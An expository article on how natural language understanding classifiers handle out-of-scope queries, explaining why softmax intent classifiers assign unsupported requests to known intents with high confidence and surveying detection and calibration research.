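# Out-of-distribution queries to natural language understanding models and their forced assignment to a known intent

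## Intents, scope and queries from outside

A natural language understanding (NLU) model is the part of a dialogue system that turns what a user types or says into a structured request that the rest of the software can act on. Phone assistants, banking chatbots and telephone booking lines all contain one. The system usually has a fixed list of request categories, called intents, such as "set an alarm" or "transfer money", each corresponding to something it can do. Users haven't seen this list, so they sometimes ask for things it doesn't cover. Such a request is called an out-of-scope query. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option, so it assigns the query to a known intent anyway, and the system may then carry out a command the user didn't give.

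### From words to a command

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson et al., 2019) defines intent classification as working out which action from a fixed set the user wants. In its data, "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" belongs to the intent *transfer*, and "nuke all items on my todo list" belongs to *todo list update*. A complete request also needs details, such as an amount and two accounts, but the intent determines which command those details are for. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) calls intent classification the most important role of an NLU model.

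*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) describes the stages of RoomLine, a system that took telephone bookings for 13 conference rooms on a university campus. Two speech recognisers ran in parallel, and each produced a text of what the caller had said. A parser searched each text for phrases that its grammar covered and built a structured reading from them. The system then scored the readings and sent the highest-scoring one to the dialogue manager, which decided what to do next. The dialogue manager looked up free rooms, asked the caller about room size, and offered a reservation. A template-based generator and a speech synthesiser produced the spoken replies. In later assistants, a trained classifier often replaces the parser and its grammar, and text chatbots have no speech stages, but the order is the same.

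The dialogue manager acts on the intent that the model assigns to a query. If that intent is *cancel reservation*, the system cancels the reservation, whatever the caller meant, unless it asks for confirmation first.

Confidence is the score a model gives its chosen intent, often the highest of the probabilities it assigns to the known intents. Rejection means not acting on an interpretation whose confidence is below a preset threshold. Rejecting an interpretation results in a non-understanding, and accepting a wrong one results in a misunderstanding.

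### The closed world and the open one

According to Zheng and colleagues, most neural NLU models rely on a closed-world assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. *DOC* (2017), a paper on classifying text documents, defines the assumption by labels instead, requiring every class in the test data to have appeared in training. A shared distribution more or less guarantees shared labels, but shared labels don't guarantee a shared distribution, because users can ask only for supported things and still phrase them in ways the training data never contained. Much of the confusion over terms in this field comes from this difference.

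Larson and colleagues surveyed the available datasets in 2019 and found that most had label sets meant to cover every query. A model could therefore score very well on them without being tested on a single request it should reject.

The open-world replacement asks for two things at once. Zheng and colleagues set it up as follows. Developers have a training set of pairs (x, y), where x is an utterance and y is one of m intents, and all the pairs come from an in-domain distribution, P_ind. In use, an utterance may come from P_ind or from some other distribution, P_ood. The classifier must

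1. reject x if x comes from P_ood, and
2. predict the correct intent of x if x comes from P_ind.

A natural language understanding model must reject queries that fit no known intent and classify the rest correctly. Either task is trivial without the other. A system that rejects everything catches every unsupported query but is useless, while an ordinary classifier may handle supported queries very well but assigns every unsupported one to a known intent. Zheng and colleagues care most about rejecting unsupported inputs, since accepting one "may lead to catastrophic failure".

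The task is hard because P_ood is usually unknown or too large to explore. A developer can collect a hundred ways of asking for an alarm, but any sample of out-of-distribution queries will miss most of them.

Rejected queries can also be used to extend the system. *Open-world machine learning* (2024), a review of the wider field, describes a cycle in which the model rejects unknown inputs, finds new classes among them, and learns those classes without retraining from scratch. Larson and colleagues mention a simpler version, in which developers look through the out-of-scope queries to see what they might build next.

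### Weather, windows and "erase reservation"

"Outside" covers several different situations, and Bohus and Rudnicky's room-booking examples separate them well.

- A caller asks RoomLine about the weather. The request is out of domain: it has nothing to do with booking rooms.
- A caller asks whether a conference room has windows. This is squarely about conference rooms, but the system has no function that answers it. Bohus and Rudnicky's term is "out-of-application-scope".
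- A caller says "erase reservation". RoomLine can cancel reservations, and its grammar includes "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation", but not "erase".

(They also count speech recognition errors, such as "Thursday" heard as "Friday", and these caused most of RoomLine's failures. There the caller asked for something supported in words the grammar knew, so the problem is a different one.)

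RoomLine can't help a caller who asks about the weather or the windows, so it should decline, ideally while saying what it does offer. If a caller says "erase reservation", it should cancel the reservation. That request is in scope, even though the input is unfamiliar and in that sense out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data used to build the model.

Trained classifiers have at best reduced the "erase" problem, although they generalise across wordings in a way that a hand-built grammar cannot. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) tested this generalisation in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches* by matching intents that mean the same thing in different public datasets. For example, "Tomorrow i would like an alarm for 9 tomorrow" comes from one dataset and "wake me up after 2 hours" from another, and both ask for an alarm. They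 trained classifiers on one dataset's wording and tested them on the other's. This change in wording is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y|x), the relation between an input and its correct label, stays the same.

On Khosla and Gangadharaiah's smaller benchmark, which also contains out-of-scope queries, the overall accuracy of one of the strongest methods fell from 95.2 percent on familiar wording to 86.9 percent on unfamiliar wording. In the run they examine, a model with no option to reject got only 2 of the unfamiliar "date" queries wrong, but with that option it got 24 wrong, in a test set with 30 queries per intent. The model seems to have rejected most of these "date" queries even though it could classify them correctly. Khosla and Gangadharaiah think the new wording lowered its confidence below the threshold. This is one intent in one run,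 though they report a similar trend for other methods.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features, which bear on the correct label, and background features, which don't. An unseen class is a semantic shift, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A change of genre or style is a background shift. They trained a sentiment classifier on short movie reviews and then gave it Yelp reviews of businesses. A detector based on the probability a language model assigned to the text could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly (it scored 98.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Yet the classifier was right on 94.4 percent of the Yelp reviews, compared with 93.8 percent of the movie reviews. An input can therefore be easy to identify as out of distribution and still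 get a correct answer. Other tasks are less robust to a change of source. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 22.6 points. Even so, Arora, Huang and He suggest that where the shift is mostly background, adapting the model may be more worthwhile than detecting the unfamiliar inputs.

### What the papers call them

The literature does not keep these things apart. "OOD" abbreviates both "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution", and authors disagree about what either one covers.

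Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Neural sentence embedding using only in-domain sentences for out-of-domain sentence detection*, judge whether a request is out of domain by its topic. If a system for schedules and messages receives "Would you recommend Italian restaurants for me?", the request is out of domain because restaurants aren't among the system's topics. But they also describe the task as deciding whether the system can respond appropriately, which is a different test, since the windows question is on topic and RoomLine still can't answer it.

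Zheng and colleagues use "out-of-domain" for anything the system does not support. One of their datasets comes from Bixby, Samsung's assistant, and covers 67 domains divided into 1,310 intents. They randomly chose 310 of these intents to treat as out of domain, although the domains themselves stayed in the system. *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (2021) defines an out-of-domain utterance as one the system does not support, but a few lines later it defines the detection task as spotting utterances drawn from a different distribution. Read literally, the second definition would require the system to reject "erase reservation", which probably no one wants.

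Here is how three of the definitions sort the room-booking examples.

| Definition of an outside input | Weather | Windows | "Erase reservation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its topic is not among the system's domains (Ryu and colleagues) | outside | inside | inside |
| No supported intent covers it (Larson and colleagues) | outside | outside | inside |
| It does not come from the training distribution (Arora, Huang and He) | outside | outside | outside, if the training data had no such wording |

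The decision whether to act depends on the middle row. A query is out of scope relative to a list of intents and out of distribution relative to the training data, so neither can be determined from the query alone. "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope in Larson and colleagues' data, though many phones would handle it. The boundary also moves over time. Ryu and colleagues point out that when developers add a domain to a system, they have to recheck their collection of out-of-domain sentences because some are now in-domain.

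### Near and far

Out-of-scope queries also differ in how closely they resemble supported ones. A near out-of-scope query shares its topic or wording with requests the system supports, as the windows question does. A far one, such as the weather question put to a booking line, shares little of either.

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, distinguish out-of-scope queries by domain. For a banking system, a request for an online TV service is out-of-domain and out-of-scope, while a request for a banking service that the system lacks is in-domain and out-of-scope. To get in-domain, out-of-scope test queries, they removed intents from an existing list, choosing ones similar to intents they kept. For example, they removed the intent for asking when a bill is due but kept the one for asking how much the bill is. *Diversity-grounded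 Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection* (2024) similarly removes half the intents of a banking or travel domain and calls the resulting queries "near-OOD".

Other papers use a finer scale. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran and colleagues, 2023) grades whole datasets as near, far or distinct, based on how similar they intuitively seem to people to the training text. *OpenAutoNLU* (Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues, 2026) uses four grades for intent classifiers: queries for removed intents in a category that the system still serves, queries for removed intents in other categories, queries from a different dataset, and strings of random letters.

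The grade makes a large difference to measured performance. Zheng and colleagues ran the same classifiers on two sets of unsupported inputs: Bixby requests for the 310 removed intents, and chitchat and nonsense from Bixby's user logs. With plain confidence as the score, separation of supported from unsupported inputs was 72.7 for the removed intents and 88.4 for the chitchat and nonsense, on the scale where 50 is chance. Their best method reached 75.9 and 98.6. The set-up probably widens the gap somewhat, because the classifier's labels were the 67 domains, so a query for a removed intent still had a label that fitted its topic. But the direction is as expected, and a detection figure is hard to interpret without knowing how near the test queries were to supported ones.

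How close an out-of-scope query is to the supported ones also depends on which domains the system covers. Larson and colleagues describe their out-of-scope queries as often similar in topic to the supported ones. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 of those queries, found only 4 relevant to banking and none to credit cards, and concluded that the set is a poor test within a single domain. Both can be right, because Larson and colleagues' system covers ten domains, and a query may be close to one of them but far from banking.

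### Why users ask for what isn't there

Larson and colleagues argue that out-of-scope queries are "inevitable" because most users will not fully know what a system can do. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a phone built without Bluetooth, whose owner makes the reasonable request that the assistant turn Bluetooth on. They add that users of their real system make unsupported requests that resemble supported ones because they don't fully know what it can do. Neither paper gives the share of live traffic that falls out of scope.

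RoomLine provides some direct evidence of what callers know. The experimenters told participants at the outset that they could say "Help" at any time, and participants did so in 7 of 226 sessions. Nobody discovered the other help commands, such as "what can I say?". Callers rarely or never used some of the working functions, such as asking for a larger room, but they made requests the system did not support, such as "go back!" or a room for "Monday or Tuesday" (the system could not handle "or"). Almost all of the unsupported requests were, like these, close to what the system could do. That may not hold in ordinary use, because participants were working through set booking tasks and had little reason to ask about unrelated topics such as the weather.

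Bohus and Rudnicky suggest telling users more about what the system can do and steering them towards it, though they don't say how. This was reasonable for a phone line that booked 13 rooms, but users of a system with 1,310 intents won't listen to a list of them all.

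## How an unsupported query is assigned to a known intent

An ordinary classifier runs the same three steps on every input, and the last step can only return a known intent. It therefore assigns a known intent to an unsupported request even when it is working correctly.

### Encode, score, take the largest

First, an encoder turns the text into a vector h, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. The encoder is usually a neural network, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that its developers have already trained on large amounts of general text. Second, a final layer computes a score (a "logit") for each intent k:

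z_k = w_k·h + b_k

Here w_k is a list of weights as long as h, and b_k is a single number called the bias. The dot product w_k·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, so a feature counts for intent k if its weight is positive and against it if negative. Third, the classifier returns the intent with the largest score. Most systems also convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, but that doesn't change which one is largest.

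With m intents, every h produces m scores, one of which is the largest (ties aside), so the classifier always returns an intent. Even a string of random letters or an empty message gets one, because the encoder produces a vector for it too. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, describes the classifier as a function from all possible inputs to probabilities over the K known classes. These probabilities must add up to one, so no probability is left for an unknown class. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) notes that deep networks share this closed design with many older machine learning tools.

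The same thing is visible in the geometry. Intent k outscores intent j wherever

(w_k − w_j)·h + (b_k − b_j) > 0

and the points where the left side equals zero form a flat boundary between the two. The region of intent k is the set of points where it wins all of these comparisons. Together the regions fill the whole space, including the parts far from any training example. If a developer adds an intent and leaves the other weights alone, the new intent takes its region from the existing ones. An explicit out-of-scope intent would do the same, with a region that depends on the examples used to train it.

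### What "nearest" means

A common way to describe all this is that the classifier picks the "nearest" intent. To see when that is true, treat w_k as a prototype of intent k, a point in the same space as h. The squared distance from the query to the prototype is

‖h − w_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 w_k·h + ‖w_k‖²

and since ‖h‖² is the same for every intent, the closest prototype is the one with the largest w_k·h − ‖w_k‖²/2.

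The intent with the highest score always has the prototype closest to the query if b_k = −‖w_k‖²/2 for every intent k, up to a constant shared by all intents. This condition holds when all prototypes have the same length and all biases are equal, but ordinary training doesn't enforce it.

If the biases do not satisfy b_k = −‖w_k‖²/2, the classifier can pick an intent other than the one with the nearest prototype. Suppose the prototypes are w_1 = (3, 0) and w_2 = (1, 0) and both biases are zero. A query at h = (1, 0) lies exactly on the second prototype, but it scores 3 for the first intent and 1 for the second, so the classifier picks the first. With the biases the formula requires, −4.5 and −0.5, the scores become −1.5 and 0.5, and the classifier picks the second.

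Some trained models may assign a query to roughly the nearest intent. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 150 intents of Larson and colleagues' dataset and computed each intent's centroid, the average of its encoded queries. The centroids had nearly the same length (mean 19.75, standard deviation 0.23) and were almost at right angles to each other. If the model's weight vectors follow the same pattern and its biases are about equal, the intent it chooses is roughly the nearest one. But Podolskiy and colleagues measured centroids, which needn't match the weight vectors. In a convolutional network, an older design, the centroid lengths varied several times as much.

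Even where a model literally picks the nearest of 150 prototypes, that prototype may still be far from the query. The distance is measured between encodings, so two requests may be close because they share a phrase, even if they ask for different things.

### "Turn on the Bluetooth please"

Zheng and colleagues explain how an unsupported query is assigned to a known intent using the example of a phone that has no Bluetooth. "Turn on the Bluetooth please" follows the pattern "Turn on ... please", which many supported requests also follow.

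This simplified example uses invented numbers. The phone has three intents, *wifi_on*, *torch_on* and *set_alarm*. Each phrase adds a fixed amount to each intent's score, and all the biases are zero. "Bluetooth" never occurred in the training data, so it adds nothing to any score.

| | wifi_on | torch_on | set_alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "turn on" | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| "Bluetooth" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "the", "please" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
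| Total | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The classifier returns *wifi_on*, and the phone turns on its wifi. "Bluetooth" is the only word that distinguishes this request from those the phone can carry out, but it has no effect on the result. "Turn on the dishwasher please" would get the same scores. Even the choice of wifi over the torch may be an accident, for example if more of the wifi training examples contained "turn on".

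Real encoders don't add up phrases like this. "Bluetooth" usually appears in the general text used to pre-train an encoder, which probably places the word near "wifi". If so, the word does count, but in favour of the wrong intent.

Trained classifiers do make this kind of mistake. *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that searches for sentences that cause it. The method hides each word of a training query in turn to find the one that contributes most to the correct intent's score. It then swaps that word for one with a different meaning, chosen to disturb the classifier as little as possible, and keeps the new sentence only if the classifier still returns the old intent. Choi and colleagues checked by hand 200 sentences generated from ATIS, a set of air travel queries, and found that 186 were out of domain. In one of the other 14, the method had changed "fare" to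 "airplane" in a request for the cheapest round trip from Orlando to Kansas City, which made it a question about flights. The new sentence was still in domain because flights were a supported intent, but the classifier still labelled it as a question about fares.

Because the method discards every sentence whose label changes, we can't use the 186 sentences to estimate how often a real user's request would be misread this way. Choi and colleagues also didn't require the sentences to be fluent. But the first round of the search produced about 2,000 such sentences on ATIS, so they aren't rare.

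### What a model learns when it only has to separate intents

Standard training on intent labels rewards a classifier only for telling the known intents apart. In the conference talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) says that supervised deep learning learns only the features sufficient for this. The phone in the example needs a feature like "turn on" to separate the alarm from the other two intents, and "wifi" and "torch" to separate those two from each other. Lacking a Bluetooth feature would not cause it to misclassify any training example.

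Naming one of k classes takes log₂ k bits, rounded up, which is 8 bits for 150 intents. Garrepalli therefore expects a classifier to discard information about the input until little more than the class remains. Detecting a new kind of input would seem to require a model of what inputs normally look like, which needs far more than 8 bits.

The features that survive may also be irrelevant to the intent. In ATIS, 797 of the 4,334 training queries for the flight intent contain "Denver", and Choi and colleagues report that their method can treat a name this frequent as central to an intent. A classifier that relied on it might well assign a question about Denver's museums to the flight intent.

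Garrepalli's argument describes an ideal, and real encoders keep more than the minimum. But the extra information can have no effect on which intent the final layer selects. For a given h, that selection depends only on the differences between weight vectors and on the biases, and for 150 intents the weight differences span at most 149 dimensions. If h has 768 numbers, a common size, it can move any distance in at least 619 dimensions without changing the selected intent. An unusual word could move h a long way in one of those directions, and the classifier would still return the same intent.

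The encoder can lose information about the important word, or the information can remain but not affect the scores. Garrepalli devised a test to distinguish these cases in image classifiers. He trained a detector on labelled examples of known and novel classes, giving it only the encoded vectors. If this detector fails, the encodings lack the information needed to tell known classes from novel ones. He concluded that both the encodings and the methods for scoring them needed improvement.

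### The familiarity hypothesis

The largest score can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposed treating an image as novel when its highest logit is low, and this rule matched or beat much more elaborate methods. To explain this, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis in 2022, which holds that the rule works mainly because novel images lack familiar features and that it hardly responds to their novel features.

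In the invented phone example, suppose "wifi" adds 4 to the *wifi_on* score. Then "Turn on the wifi please" scores 7 and the Bluetooth request scores 3. The Bluetooth request scores lower because it lacks "wifi"; the word "Bluetooth" does not affect its score.

Dietterich and Guyer's evidence comes from images. In one experiment, they trained a network on six classes from a standard image set and showed it images from four others. Images of the known classes strongly activated about 10 features on average, and images of the new classes about 6. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to find out which features depended on it. When they showed the network objects from new classes, weaker activation of the features that normally count towards a known class explained virtually all of the variation in the novelty score.

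They also tested whether hiding a known object makes it look novel, as it should if the rule depends on familiar features. Blurring the known objects reduced the separation of known from novel images, from 67.1 to 54.0 on the scale where 50 is chance. Training on 80 additional classes, which should give the network more specific features, raised separation from 75.7 to 88.6. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) later reported results that agreed with the hypothesis, again on images.

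The hypothesis predicts two types of failure with close counterparts in dialogue. A photograph with one familiar and one novel object should be classified as known, because the familiar object activates all the expected features. The Bluetooth request similarly puts a familiar "turn on" next to an unfamiliar noun. A partly hidden known object should be classified as novel, and "erase reservation" is similar because the familiar verb is missing. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where classifiers confidently mistake new categories for very similar known ones.

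There are several objections to the original case, which rested partly on the finding that novel inputs have shorter encoded vectors, as they should if they activate fewer features. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR* that the previous best method relied on the opposite observation, that novel inputs have longer vectors. They see no consistent pattern.

They also think the hypothesis doesn't explain why the scores respond only to familiar features. They argue that training gives each class many weights close to zero, which suppress features that matter only for other classes, and that this also suppresses signs of novelty. In one case they compared images of a known class with the novel images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the novel ones, too close to be much use in telling them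 apart. When they also compared the unweighted features with the average for that class, the combined scores were 0.647 and 0.369. So the encoding contained signs of novelty, but the final layer had mostly suppressed them. They add that a large enough unfamiliar feature can overwhelm a small weight and raise the score of a known class, in which case the mistake isn't due to familiarity.

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the highest logit would detect novelty better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far h is from the nearest class centroid and gives extra weight to directions in which known inputs hardly vary. They reasoned that this distance counts every feature, including those irrelevant to the class. On their six-class image test, the highest logit scored 88.3 and the distance scored 59.7. But Podolskiy and colleagues found that the distance worked better on text. With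 RoBERTa on Larson and colleagues' data, it scored 98.4, while the highest softmax probability scored 97.1. The out-of-scope queries differed from the supported ones mainly in directions beyond the first 150 or so, where supported queries barely vary.

This refutation is incomplete, because Podolskiy and colleagues compared the distance with softmax probabilities, not raw logits. However, softmax probabilities and raw logits performed almost equally on Dietterich and Guyer's images. The distance's advantage also depends on the encoder and the data. It did worse than softmax with a convolutional network on another dataset, and *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that it performs poorly when there are few training examples.

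The hypothesis therefore seems more plausible for the scores than for the encodings. The scores that choose an intent probably depend mostly on familiar features, though all the direct evidence for this comes from images. The encodings from a pre-trained text encoder with enough training data can still show that a query is unusual. But even Podolskiy and colleagues' best method accepted "read my friend's text message" in a system that could only send texts.

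### When two intents cover the same request

So far the known intents have looked like natural categories with an outside. Their boundaries are partly a matter of convention, as developers discover when they combine datasets. Larson and Leach (2022), in *Redwood*, reviewed the intents of 13 public datasets and used 285 pairs that collide, meaning that a good number of the queries under one intent overlap in meaning with queries under the other. (A caption in the paper mentions 570 intents with collisions, but that is exactly twice 285, so it seems to count each pair from both sides.)

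In their simplest experiment, they trained a BERT classifier on the 150 intents of Larson and colleagues' dataset, and it classified every weather query in the test set correctly. They then added a second weather intent from another dataset and retrained the model. Accuracy on the same weather queries fell to 60 percent. Presumably most of the new "errors" were queries assigned to the other weather intent, which a user might not notice, but it would matter if the two intents triggered different commands.

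The effect also appeared when Larson and Leach joined all the datasets without resolving the collisions. A classifier reached 86.1 percent accuracy on this version, compared with 91.3 percent on their cleaned version, which also had fewer intents (451 instead of 619). In the uncleaned version, accuracy averaged 91 percent for intents with no collision and 80 percent for those with one, but 89 percent for the 13 intents with six. Larson and Leach suggest that a large model can learn fine distinctions even between overlapping intents.

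Some colliding intents are only superficially similar. "Please start calling me Mandy" asks an assistant to use a different name for the user, while "How do i change my name", from an insurance dataset, asks the company to correct its records. Larson and Leach count these intents as colliding, and a developer building a single assistant that offers both services would have to decide which queries belong to which intent.

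Developers similarly decide what counts as unsupported. If the phone had one broad intent for turning things on, with the name of the device as a detail to fill in, the Bluetooth request would get the correct intent. The phone would then fail to find a device called Bluetooth, and ordinary software can detect that failure and report it to the user.

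## Why the wrong intent can come with high confidence

Many unsupported queries get high confidence, so rejecting low-confidence interpretations doesn't stop them. The high confidence comes partly from the formula that turns scores into probabilities and partly from how training sets the size of the scores.

### What softmax leaves out

The softmax function converts the scores z_1, ..., z_m into probabilities:

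p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_m))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_k) gives an equivalent form:

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−(z_k − z_j)))

The second form contains only differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score does not change the confidence. Confidence therefore measures how far the chosen intent is ahead of the others, not how well the query fits that intent in absolute terms.

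| Scores for three intents | Confidence in the first |
|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 |
| (−3, −5, −5) | 0.79 |
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.995 |

In the second row, the evidence counts against all three intents. The first intent is only the least bad match, but it gets the same confidence as in the first row. The third row triples the scores in the first row. The order of the intents is the same, but the combined probability of the second and third intents falls from 21 percent to half a percent.

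A longer list of intents makes high confidence harder to reach. With 150 intents, a lead of 2 over every other intent gives a confidence of only 0.05, and the lead has to be 7.2 for confidence to reach 0.9. Training does produce leads that large.

### Why training widens the gaps

Developers usually train these classifiers to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a training query whose correct intent is y, the loss is

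L = −log p_y = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_j)))

If the first intent is correct, the scores (2, 0, 0) give a loss of 0.24 and the scores (6, 0, 0) give 0.005. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap between the correct intent's score and the others always lowers it. Once a classifier gets every training query right, multiplying all its final-layer weights and biases by 3 reduces the loss further without changing any of its decisions.

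If a linear classifier can separate the classes and nothing penalises large weights, no finite weights minimise the loss. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) gives the corresponding result for gradient descent, the standard training procedure. The weights converge in direction, towards the boundary with the widest margin, but their length can keep growing.

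In practice, developers limit this growth by stopping training or penalising large weights. But the resulting scale of the weights applies to every query. If training triples the weights and biases, an out-of-scope query that would have scored (2, 0, 0) scores (6, 0, 0). The loss does not penalise this wider gap between scores, because an ordinary training set contains no out-of-scope queries.

### Calibration depends on the queries used to measure it

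A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these gaps, weighting each group by its size.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides every score by a number T before the softmax. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes choosing the T that gives the lowest loss on validation data. With T = 3, the scores (6, 0, 0) become (2, 0, 0) again, and the chosen intent stays the same. This can work very well on familiar queries. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), it cut the calibration error 13-fold, to 0.040, on MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to voice assistants.

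A calibrated confidence score matches a classifier's accuracy only on average over a particular set of queries. Suppose 100 in-scope queries each get a confidence of 0.9 and the classifier is right on 90 of them, so it is calibrated on those queries. If 50 out-of-scope queries also get 0.9, only 90 of the 150 answers are right, which is 60 percent. A validation set of only in-scope queries can't reveal this problem. Temperature scaling also can't calibrate the classifier on out-of-scope queries alone. Every known intent is wrong for them, so the correct confidence is zero, but with m known intents the highest probability is always at least 1/m.

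*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that grade text, gives two conditions for using reweighted old data in place of new data. The relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, and the old data must cover the new inputs. In a booking system, "Erase reservation" meets the first condition but perhaps not the second. A question about the weather has no valid label in such a system.

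Calibration can worsen on unfamiliar text even when every input has a correct label. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, fine-tuned two encoders to sort social media posts into four emotions. The encoders' average calibration errors were 0.129 and 0.134 on the datasets they were trained on, and 0.226 and 0.195 on other datasets. A temperature estimated on the familiar dataset reduced the errors on the others only to between 0.10 and 0.12, while one estimated from labelled posts in the new dataset reduced them to 0.059. To use the second method for out-of-scope queries, a developer would first have to collect some.

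Even a superficial change to the input can make a model's confidence less reliable. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that converting ordinary text to capital letters raised one fine-tuned model's calibration error from 0.056 to 0.202. A correction fitted on the ordinary text reduced the error to 0.160, and one fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.091.

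Confidence can also stop being higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is worse than being too high across the board. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) measured how well an encoder's confidence separated correct answers from errors when finding names of companies and other entities in financial text. The score was 92.2 on familiar text, 63.3 on news and 61.5 on tweets, where 50 is chance.

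Distribution shift doesn't always cause overconfidence, though. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that was under-confident on text from a new source. Temperature scaling can also make overconfidence worse if the fitted temperature is below 1, because dividing the logits by it widens the gaps between them. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) found that such temperatures, fitted on one collection of chest X-rays, raised the confidence of wrong predictions on another.

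### The ReLU theorem

Confidence can be too high on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in one common family of networks, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

These networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, t) for an input t. A unit is therefore either "on", passing its input through, or "off", returning zero. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the whole network reduces to

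f(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row v_k for each class. A function of this form is called affine. Another pattern of units gives another V and another a. Since there are finitely many units, there are finitely many patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. The network is piecewise affine, which means that it computes one affine function in each region. Convolutions, residual connections and the usual forms of pooling all preserve this property.

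The theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region. Then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

Here "almost every" leaves out only a set of inputs with zero volume. The proof follows the input as α increases:

1. The points αx form a straight ray. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and come back. With only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.
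2. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k. Because the rows differ, one class k* has the largest v_k·x outright for almost every x.
3. The lead of k* over any other class j is α(v_k* − v_j)·x + (a_k* − a_j), which grows in proportion to α. Each exp(−lead) in the softmax goes to zero, so the confidence goes to 1.

For example, suppose three classes have scores of 0.5α, 0.3α and 0.1α. The confidence is 0.40 at α = 1 and 0.87 at α = 10. At α = 100 it is about two billionths below 1.

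Dividing the scores by a temperature T doesn't help, because the lead is also divided by T but still grows without limit. For the same reason, no rejection threshold below 1 will catch all of these inputs. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on identical rows very weak, and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant.

The theorem depends on both the softmax and scores that keep growing. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are weighted sums of bumps centred on training examples. Far from the examples, every bump fades to zero, the scores become equal, and the confidence falls to about 1/K for K classes.

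They also tested the theorem by scaling up images of random noise until trained networks gave 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor needed ranged from 1.5 to 28.1, depending on the training dataset. These factors aren't very large, though a scaled image usually contains pixel values that no valid image has.

### An extra class whose score grows faster

Adding a "none of these" class may not solve the problem. If its score is also affine in each region, the theorem applies to all K + 1 classes and doesn't determine which of them scores highest far from the training data.

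Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give the extra class a different kind of score:

z_none = u_1 h_1² + ... + u_d h_d² + b, with every u_i > 0

Here h_1 to h_d are the numbers in the encoded vector. The known classes have scores linear in h, so if h grows without limit, the squared terms in the extra class's score eventually exceed them. Rashid and colleagues prove that, as long as the weights and biases are finite, scaling an input never drives the confidence in a known class to 1. A stronger theorem applies to ReLU networks whose rows meet a condition similar to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem. In these networks, the extra class gets the highest score for almost any input, once the input is scaled up enough.

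The extra class may overtake a known class only very far from the training data. With a single feature h, suppose a known class scores 5h and the extra class scores 0.1h² − 4. At h = 10 the known class leads by 50 to 6, and the extra class overtakes it only at about h = 51. Closer to the training data, the result depends on how the extra class was trained, so Rashid and colleagues also train it on an auxiliary set of 300,000 random images.

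In their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the guarantee for far-away inputs adds little for more ordinary ones. The figures are the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

| Method | Noise scaled up 10,000 times | Unfamiliar inputs in the normal pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100.0 | 51.1 |
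| Ordinary "none" class | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| "None" class with squared features | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Density model fitted to the encodings | 0.0 | 38.0 |

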